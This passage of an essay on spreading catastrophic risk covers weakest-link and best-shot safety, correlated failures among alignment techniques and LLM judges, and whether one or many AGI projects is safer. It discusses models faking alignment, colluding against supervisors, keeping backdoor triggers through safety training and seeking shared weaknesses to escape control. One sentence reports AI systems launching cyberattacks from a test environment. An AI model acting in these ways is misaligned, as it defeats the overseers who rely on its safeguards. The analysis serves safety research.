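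Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions with players who made their choices in turn. As the theory predicted, players relied on others least in the weakest-link game and most in the best-shot game. This is encouraging for dangers that everybody wants to avoid, but a company or government may gain so much from a risky project that it accepts weaker safeguards than others would.

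Larger groups are also more likely to include somebody careless. In Varian's model, adding builders makes a weakest-link system less reliable if they differ in how hard they find the work, but makes no difference if they are all alike. Adding virus laboratories raises the risk even if all of them are equally careful, because any of them can be unlucky. A common safety standard can deal with an unusually careless laboratory, but governments can reduce the risk from bad luck only by lowering every laboratory's chance of a leak or allowing fewer laboratories.

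Varian finds that making one party pay for every failure works when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, but not when it depends on the weakest link. In the weakest-link case, people who expect full compensation have no reason to maintain their own section, so courts should instead set a required level of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Since nobody could sue after an extinction, inspectors would have to check the level of care in advance.

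Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort AI safety work in a similar way. They suggest that shared standards for testing AI depend on everyone's combined effort. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development in any country could endanger all the others. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended) could be a best shot, because others could use it once somebody discovered it. For best-shot work, they recommend concentrating resources on the most important technical problems.

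Their advice makes sense as long as it allows more than one approach to each problem. In Hirshleifer's best-shot case, the largest effort reliably produces the most, so additional efforts are wasted. But when nobody knows which approach will work, five independent attempts can be worth far more than one large one.

A safety method can also start as a best-shot problem and become a weakest-link problem once it is discovered. One team is enough to discover the method, but every developer whose system could cause a catastrophe without it has to adopt it. A funder can help with discovery by paying for more teams. Getting everyone to adopt the method becomes harder as the number of developers grows, which is one reason people disagree about how many organisations should build the most advanced AI.

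### Butterflies and settlements

Spreading people across different places is a best-shot strategy, because humanity survives if at least one group does. Toby Newberry discusses this strategy in an EA Forum essay, *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, where "modularity" means arranging civilisation so that a disaster in one part doesn't destroy the others.

Newberry starts with butterflies that live in small groups in separate meadows. A storm or a disease of the plants they depend on can easily wipe out a group. If the groups were completely isolated, they would all eventually die out. The butterflies fly poorly, but the wind occasionally carries one to another meadow, where it can start a new group. The species survives as long as butterflies resettle empty meadows faster than the existing groups die out.

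Resettlement can greatly lower the risk for people too. Suppose there are two settlements, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of destruction every year. If nobody ever rebuilds a lost settlement, the chance that both will be gone is about 40 per cent within a century and about 99 per cent within 500 years. If survivors from one can always rebuild the other before the next year begins, humanity dies out only if both settlements fall in the same year. The chance of that is 0.01 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 500 years. If rebuilding takes ten years, the yearly risk is more than ten times as high, because the remaining settlement has no backup in the meantime.

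According to Newberry, Sandberg's manuscript *Grand Futures* uses a simple model of this kind to show that a civilisation spread across space could last for an extremely long time even if each part remained vulnerable. The model assumes that the risks to different parts are fully independent, and the result can change completely if they aren't.

Suppose that, besides their separate 1 per cent risks, the two settlements share a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of a disaster that destroys both. The total yearly risk of extinction, assuming quick rebuilding, would be:

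| Settlements | All lost to separate disasters | All lost to a shared disaster | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 0.1% | about 1.1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.1% | about 0.1% |

Adding a second settlement cuts the total risk to a tenth. Adding a third makes almost no difference, because the shared disaster already accounts for more than nine tenths of the remaining risk. With two settlements, halving the shared risk would lower the total to about 0.06 per cent, which no number of extra settlements could achieve. Over a century, two settlements would face a risk of about 10 per cent, or 6 per cent if the shared risk were halved.

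Newberry expects modularity to help at least somewhat against asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and both natural and engineered pandemics. It is unlikely to help against unaligned AI, because the AI could look for survivors and follow them.

Newberry considers two ways to escape an AI and finds neither promising. The first is to leave Earth too fast to be caught, but a laser beam would always be faster than the ship, and pursuers with better engines might eventually catch up. The second is to disguise a ship as an asteroid. Sandberg thinks hiding an unpowered ship might be possible, but hiding one while it accelerates looks extremely hard. Even if the escape worked, survivors who had to keep running or hiding would struggle to resettle any place they had left.

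Settlements must be separated enough to stop a disaster from spreading between them, but close enough for survivors to return. Newberry cites Ord's point that parts of the universe will eventually lose all contact with one another. That won't happen for about 100 billion years, and while it would protect each part from disasters elsewhere, it would also make resettlement impossible. An island is a better compromise for pandemics because it can close its ports during an outbreak and reopen them afterwards.

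Newberry thinks people have focused too much on settling space and recommends starting with a particular danger. A "safe city" for pandemics would limit travel and imports, and might encourage work such as software development that needs little of either. A city designed to survive nuclear war would need good relations with possible attackers and a way to grow food without sunlight, since smoke might block the Sun. The same food supply would help after an asteroid strike or a supervolcanic eruption. Neither city has to be on another planet, and a self-sufficient settlement in Antarctica might reduce risk about as much as one in space for far less money.

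Many cheap attempts could work as well as one expensive one. If ten cities each had an independent 20 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear winter, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 89 per cent, which is better than a single city with an 80 per cent chance. If all ten depend on the same imported fuel or on one company's spare parts, their chances are not independent and the calculation no longer holds.

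A reader who commented on the essay argued that modularity may be most valuable against dangers nobody has foreseen. Prevention usually requires people to know what they are preventing, while a separate population might survive something unexpected. Ord's estimates give this argument some support, since he considers unforeseen human-made dangers about as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe this century. But planners who follow Newberry's advice and design each refuge for one danger may lose some of this broader protection. Nobody can test that protection in advance either, because nobody can check whether two places share a weakness to an unknown danger.

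### Three questions to ask first

Before spreading a risk, a planner can ask:

- **Is one success enough?** If so, more independent attempts help, though each adds less than the one before.
- **Is one failure enough to ruin everything?** If so, each additional project adds danger, unless it only takes over part of the existing work.
- **What do the projects share?** A common method, supplier or assumption limits what extra attempts can achieve, and a danger that reaches every place limits what extra refuges can.

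Sometimes the answer to both of the first two questions is yes. Suppose a laboratory has to grow a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. It has a 50 per cent chance of producing the vaccine, a 5 per cent chance of leaking the virus and a 45 per cent chance of doing neither. If *n* independent laboratories try at once, then:

chance of a vaccine without a leak = 0.95^*n* − 0.45^*n*

With one laboratory, the chance of getting a vaccine without any leak is 50 per cent. It rises to 70 per cent with two laboratories and peaks at about 77 per cent with four, then falls to about 76 per cent with five and 60 per cent with ten. If all the laboratories used the same vaccine design, so that they succeeded or failed together, but still leaked independently, one laboratory would be best.

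The planner can do better by running the laboratories one at a time and stopping as soon as one has a vaccine. Four laboratories then give an 87 per cent chance of a vaccine without a leak, because laboratories that never start can't leak. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance approaches 91 per cent. But this takes longer, and during an outbreak people would die while the next laboratory waited its turn.

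## Do different safety methods fail together?

Nuclear power station operators use defence in depth because no single safeguard is reliable enough. They try to keep the reactor running normally, but they also monitor it and prepare for emergencies. The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

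*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind applies it to the misuse of AI. The approach is attractive because, in the paper's example, ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in ten billion. But if their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred.

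### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI:

- RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- RLAIF replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings from another AI, which follows a written set of principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a powerful model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the pupil will outperform the teacher.
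- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge rewards the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weak AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.
- In representation engineering, researchers look inside a model for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
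- Scientist AI is a design for a system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique. The table follows their own summary.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the safety tax | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
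| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude against their supervisors | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
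| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest methods to add to existing models, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. In all three, developers take a model already trained on a vast amount of text and adjust it using judgements of its answers. A model that had learned to fake good behaviour might get past all three, so a company that used them together might not have the three layers of protection it seemed to have.

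Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with the other methods, but a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than commercial models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Dung and Mai think that companies will be reluctant to accept these drawbacks, and that publicly funded projects would be better able to.

They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering, because only one condition in the table, bad generalisation from training, defeats both. Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no weakness in common, but they give two layers of protection only if somebody adopts Scientist AI despite its safety tax. The safety tax differs from the other conditions because it can prevent a technique from being used at all.

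Their main advice to researchers is that a weaker method that fails in different cases is often worth more than a stronger one that fails in the same cases. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the old one also fails, reduces the chance of both failing to 5 per cent. Adding one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the old one, reduces it to 2 per cent.

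Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They filled in the table by reasoning from earlier research, without testing the techniques against one another, and its yes-or-no entries don't show how likely each failure is. Some entries are also doubtful. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the accompanying text warns that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting those would give it four weaknesses instead of two, and it would differ less clearly from the other techniques.

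Two experimental results show safeguards overlapping. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a hidden trigger for misbehaviour into a model. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training against deliberate attacks could all fail to remove the trigger, even when combined. The second result concerns unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found the two functionally similar.

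### Programs written separately

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every version on a million random cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

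In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed an entry test. In the main test, at least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs, including ones from different companies and in different languages, had the same geometry error. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

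Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in the million cases, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed an average of 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program made, and most of the remaining failures came from mistakes that two or three programs shared.

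### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

This question matters because several of Dung and Mai's techniques use one AI to judge another. If the judge has the same blind spots as the model it is judging, it will approve mistakes it should catch.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't count as similar just for being right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent at random.

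Models from the same company or with the same underlying design were somewhat more alike. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had announced any connection between them.

Random guessing is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Goel and colleagues used a measure that also allows for each model's accuracy:

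similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how confident it is.

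Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This is a particular problem for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. In tests with 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more from this supervision on tasks where the two models' errors differed more, so the gains will shrink if models keep becoming more alike.

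### How much is another judge worth?

The formula for the variance of a portfolio of shares, turned upside down, gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes nine models from seven families were worth. Each model judged how one sentence related to another, such as whether it followed from it or contradicted it, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer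 than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Human annotators also made some of the same errors, but their panel was worth 5.8 votes.

Newer models seem no more independent than older ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Among six leading models, those from different companies were about as correlated with each other as Google's three models were.

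Adding five weaker models to those six doubled the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independence didn't always give better decisions. On the same test, the three top models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent accuracy by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5 per cent. On a set of safety judgements, where the top models had much less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 per cent to their 68.0. So adding a weaker judge helps if it is different enough from the others and not too much weaker.

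Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, came closer to testing Dung and Mai's advice. By a measure like Kohli's, even 32 models were worth only about two votes on tests of language understanding. Li and colleagues then took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six for accuracy, with models ranked 15th or lower. Even so, the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and the study's main measure of diversity rose by 25 to 56 per cent. The experiment tested judges that label text, so it gives only indirect support for combining safety techniques in the same way.

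A low average correlation can also mislead a company that checks nothing else. Hossain and colleagues altered one test so that a group of judges with the same bias would fail together. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel seem more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable.

### Shared text, shared habits

Models probably share errors partly because developers train them on much the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four families of models on features of the world's writing systems. The families came from different companies and were trained with different methods, but all four had learned from the same web, and they wrongly attributed the same features to a similar extent. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.86 to 0.95.

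If the similarity starts before safety training, different safety training may not remove it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied a model that had learned from text but had not yet been taught to follow instructions. They trained it on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor for each of five subjects. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, such as time as a river, the model used it in 48 to 92 per cent of its answers. The model did not learn an odd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, and needed five to seven copies of the same metaphor before it used it.

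Fortier and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen a model's existing habits more easily than create new ones. They tested only one small model, and metaphors are very different from deception or sabotage. But RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all come after the model's initial training on text, so a harmful tendency learned at that stage could be a problem for all three at once.

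Errors in benchmark answer keys weaken some of the evidence that models make the same mistakes. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found test questions whose official answers were wrong. Strong models that all answered such a question correctly would appear to share an error, which may account for part of the rise in similarity as models become more capable. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to a tenth of the official answers at random, and their correlation hardly changed, though mistakes in real answer keys aren't random.

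Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known claim that models give nearly identical answers to creative prompts. The original researchers counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of answers expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they responded to the same prompt. The original answers still did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Models can also disagree a good deal. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), the scores recent OpenAI and Google models gave the same texts had a correlation of only 0.61 on one measure.

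Given these studies, it is unsafe to assume that one company's model provides an independent check on another's. The studies measure ordinary mistakes by models that aren't trying to deceive anyone, so we can't infer from them how often alignment techniques would fail together in a catastrophe. The correlation could be higher in that case, because a capable model trying to escape control would look for a weakness that all its safeguards shared.

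### How funders spread their bets

The Alignment Project aims to support many lines of safety research at once. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *The Alignment Project* that the fund started in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It can also provide computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the fund received over 800 applications and that the winners work in fields as varied as mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

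The range of problems matters more than the number of grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: designing AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and stopping systems from carrying out such actions even if they attempt them. Work on the second can still protect people if work on the first fails. Dung and Mai left most methods of the second kind, such as monitoring, out of their comparison, though they expected them to be promising additions. Griffin reports that the fund also supports Scientist AI, the technique with the fewest clear weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table.

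A fund can spread its money widely and still concentrate the decisions. The Alignment Project's 16 named backers include governments and charities as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Sandberg's argument for a dozen foundations works only if they decide separately. If they pool their money and choose together, an unusual proposal may have one chance at funding instead of twelve.

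The selection process can narrow the range further. In another programme, the UK AI Security Institute received over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. This screening should remove bad proposals, but it may also remove good ones that only a few reviewers understand. Goel and colleagues suggest checking a portfolio more directly, by applying different safety methods to models and measuring how similarly the models then behave. Funders could use the results to avoid paying for the same protection twice.

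### The cost of spreading too thinly

The Alignment Project's average grant is about £450,000. That may be plenty for a mathematician with a new idea for a proof, but some approaches may achieve nothing unless they get much more.

Suppose that no approach can succeed with less than £3 million, and that each one funded at that level has an independent 20 per cent chance of success. A budget of £27 million would fund nine approaches and give about an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Dividing the same budget equally among 60 approaches would leave each with too little to succeed. Spending it all on one approach would be better than funding nine only if that raised its chance of success above about 87 per cent.

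Funders can reduce this problem by starting with small grants and then concentrating on the projects with the best results. In the example, they could spend £9 million on 60 pilot projects at £150,000 each and have £18 million left for six full attempts. This would beat funding nine approaches without pilots if the pilots helped funders choose attempts with at least a 29 per cent chance of success, rather than 20 per cent. But it works only if there is money for the second stage. The Alignment Project had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but the institute now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It still expects to offer other academic grants, and its partners may consider larger projects in future.

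The approaches that differ most from current practice are likely to suffer most from small grants. RLHF researchers can start with a model that someone else has already paid to train. Bengio's long-term plan for Scientist AI involves training its main components from scratch, and a grant of at most £1 million wouldn't cover that for a system able to compete with commercial models.

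## Is it safer for one organisation or many to build the most advanced AI?

Training a leading AI model from scratch costs so much that only a few organisations can do it, and some people want to reduce the number to one. A single developer would not have to race competitors. It would also have power that nobody else could match, and if its safety methods failed, nobody else would have tried different ones.

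Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one project with several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental task at least as well as a person. Hadshar and Davidson call development centralised when only one western project does pretraining, even if other companies then adapt and sell its models.

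### Racing, power and theft

A single western project would have no western competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety to finish first. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a government could restrain several projects by regulation without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

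Merging western projects could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling their computing power might lengthen it, which would let the merged project slow down later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause when the lead was most useful.

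A single project would almost certainly make power more concentrated. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice malpractice. The project would face less pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would probably also work more closely with the US government, since a president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. Hadshar and Davidson fear that a small group could use such a project to seize permanent control, perhaps through an AI with secret loyalties (hidden biases in favour of its developers).

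A government could build protections into the project's design, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the models or forbidding the project to lobby politicians. But because the project would have no competitors, it could survive without selling good products, and would sell them only as long as someone enforced the rules.

The main concern about theft is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A single project would have fewer systems to secure, more money to spend on security and more help from the government. But it might provoke earlier and heavier attacks. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones together. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder.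 Centralising would therefore protect better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the means and the motive to steal the weights.

They find it very unclear whether centralising would help, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That guess relies partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They haven't modelled the trade-off between misalignment and concentration of power, so someone who puts the risk of misalignment at 50 per cent could accept nearly all of their analysis and still prefer one project. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

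Keeping several companies may protect against concentrated power less than the Forethought analysis suggests, because they could all answer to the same few officials. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials limiting access to the best models to trusted partners and moving AI policy towards the intelligence agencies, while several companies still compete. He expects this to continue because the companies depend on the government's goodwill and the government depends on their technology. Officials could then use the best AI to monitor chips and everyone else's AI development, and so make their control last. Leicht therefore wants legislators, civilian agencies and outside organisations to share control.

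### Drawing from the urn

One reader objected that the analysis had missed an important danger, which is that more projects would build more AGIs even if none of them were racing, and a single misaligned system may be enough to ruin everything. The reader adapted Bostrom's urn of inventions, comparing each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. The reader wanted a single controlled process that would inspect each system, use the aligned ones for safety research, and build no more until the risk had fallen.

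The same reader made a similar argument about theft. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects, the thief has to divide the effort, and the chance of success against each might fall to 33 per cent. But the chance of stealing the weights from at least one would rise to 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. Three projects would be safer than one only if the chance of success against each fell below about 21 per cent.

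The reader invented these numbers for illustration, and they assume that a theft from any of the three projects is equally bad. A thief might get an older, less dangerous model from the weakest project. But if the projects are that unequal, the weaker ones do little to balance the power of the strongest, which was the reason for having several.

Hadshar and Davidson replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one responsible developer could improve everyone's prospects. It might find an alignment method and share it. It might show by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, which would push every developer to take the problem seriously. Or it might publish safety practices that rivals could afford to copy. The reader thought these achievements had a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk, but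 doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors.

### Can defenders contain a failure?

The disagreement is mostly about whether people with aligned AI could contain somebody else's misaligned AI. Suppose each project independently has a 40 per cent chance of building an aligned system. If one aligned system can protect everybody, having five projects instead of one raises the chance of a safe outcome from 40 to 92 per cent, because only one project has to succeed. If one misaligned system can destroy everybody, all five have to succeed, and the chance falls to 1 per cent.

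The truth could easily lie between these extremes. Let *d* be the chance that the aligned systems contain the misaligned ones when both exist. With five projects:

chance of a good outcome = 0.01 + 0.91 × *d*

Five projects are safer than one if *d* is above about 43 per cent. If each project has a 90 per cent chance of success instead, *d* has to be above about 76 per cent, because one project is already likely to succeed and the others mostly add chances to fail. With two projects, the break-even value is 50 per cent whatever each project's chance of success. The number of projects matters less if they share methods and training data, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

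The reader thought *d* was low because people are easy to kill and threaten, attackers need to succeed only once, and most of the defences that would work, such as controlling who may use advanced chips, amount to central control. Hadshar and Davidson were more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. One of them suggested that a good developer's example currently far outweighs a bad developer's mistakes, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

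The incidents of 2026 are consistent with the first half of that view. The Hugging Face attack did not become a catastrophe, and neither did the cyberattacks that Leicht says Anthropic's systems launched from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environment. These incidents are much weaker evidence about later systems, which may be far more capable. If *d* falls as AI improves, the best number of developers also falls over time. But merging developers later would mean taking far more valuable systems from far more powerful owners.

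Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes a world in which *d* is very low. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he called its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing forbidden things, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would destroy civilisation if they could. He asked readers to imagine that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current, in which case adding more responsible bomb makers would not have protected a city from the irresponsible ones.

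If AGI is such a technology, merging a handful of companies won't be enough. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* considers what would happen if individuals could get much more computing power and if unsafe AGI were much easier to build than safe AGI. Openness in AI research would then help very many people build unsafe AGI. Downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so a single careful project might not remain the only one for long. It would have to use its lead to build defences or bring in controls on everyone else.

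Accepting Bostrom's hypothesis strengthens the case for central control, but it also makes Hadshar and Davidson's main worry more serious, because the stronger policing and global governance he proposed would both concentrate power.

### Different judgements and repeated draws

The urn problem is easy to confuse with the unilateralist's curse, but the two need different remedies. The curse arises because people judge the same action differently. Suppose releasing a system would be harmful, and each developer able to release it has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one such developer, the chance of release is 10 per cent. With five, the chance rises to 41 per cent, because any one of them can release it. If all five agree to follow a majority vote, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

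Voting doesn't solve the urn problem. Five developers might correctly agree that each of their systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If they all go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is still 23 per cent, as it was for the five virus laboratories, and they can lower it only by launching fewer systems or making each one safer.

A forum where companies compare test results could therefore do a lot about mistaken judgements while leaving the number of risky launches unchanged.

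### How a race wears down safety

In the urn calculation, each project's risk stays the same however many projects there are. But rivalry can also make each project riskier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between *n* teams.

Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

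Suppose no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

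If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so it rarely bears the consequences of its own carelessness, but it still gains the same advantage from cutting safety.

The result also depends on what the teams know and on how much ability matters (*μ*). Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the full difference in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams when *μ* is 1, but only a fifth as much when *μ* is 5. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

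| What each team knows | Disaster risk when *μ* is 1: two teams | Five teams | Disaster risk when *μ* is 5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams lowers the risk in only one of the cases compared, where each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams usually helps, as does building trust between them. They also recommended steering research towards methods where cutting corners gives a team little advantage.

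The model leaves out the urn problem. Its teams can't fail if they take every precaution, so a lone team, with nobody to beat, is perfectly safe. A real developer working alone could take every precaution it knew of and still make a mistake. The model's teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they can't respond to what rivals do.

### What newer models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

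Giving every firm more computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it reduces the danger if the number of firms is below the same cutoff and increases it if the number is above. A government that only restricts computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting the number of firms can sometimes help, and so can a cautious public project, even though it adds a developer.

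Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety methods improve at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can advance. There is no danger while the leading model stays within what those methods can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If the hazard is constant beyond the safe level, the outcome depends on its size:

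- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may both race or both keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
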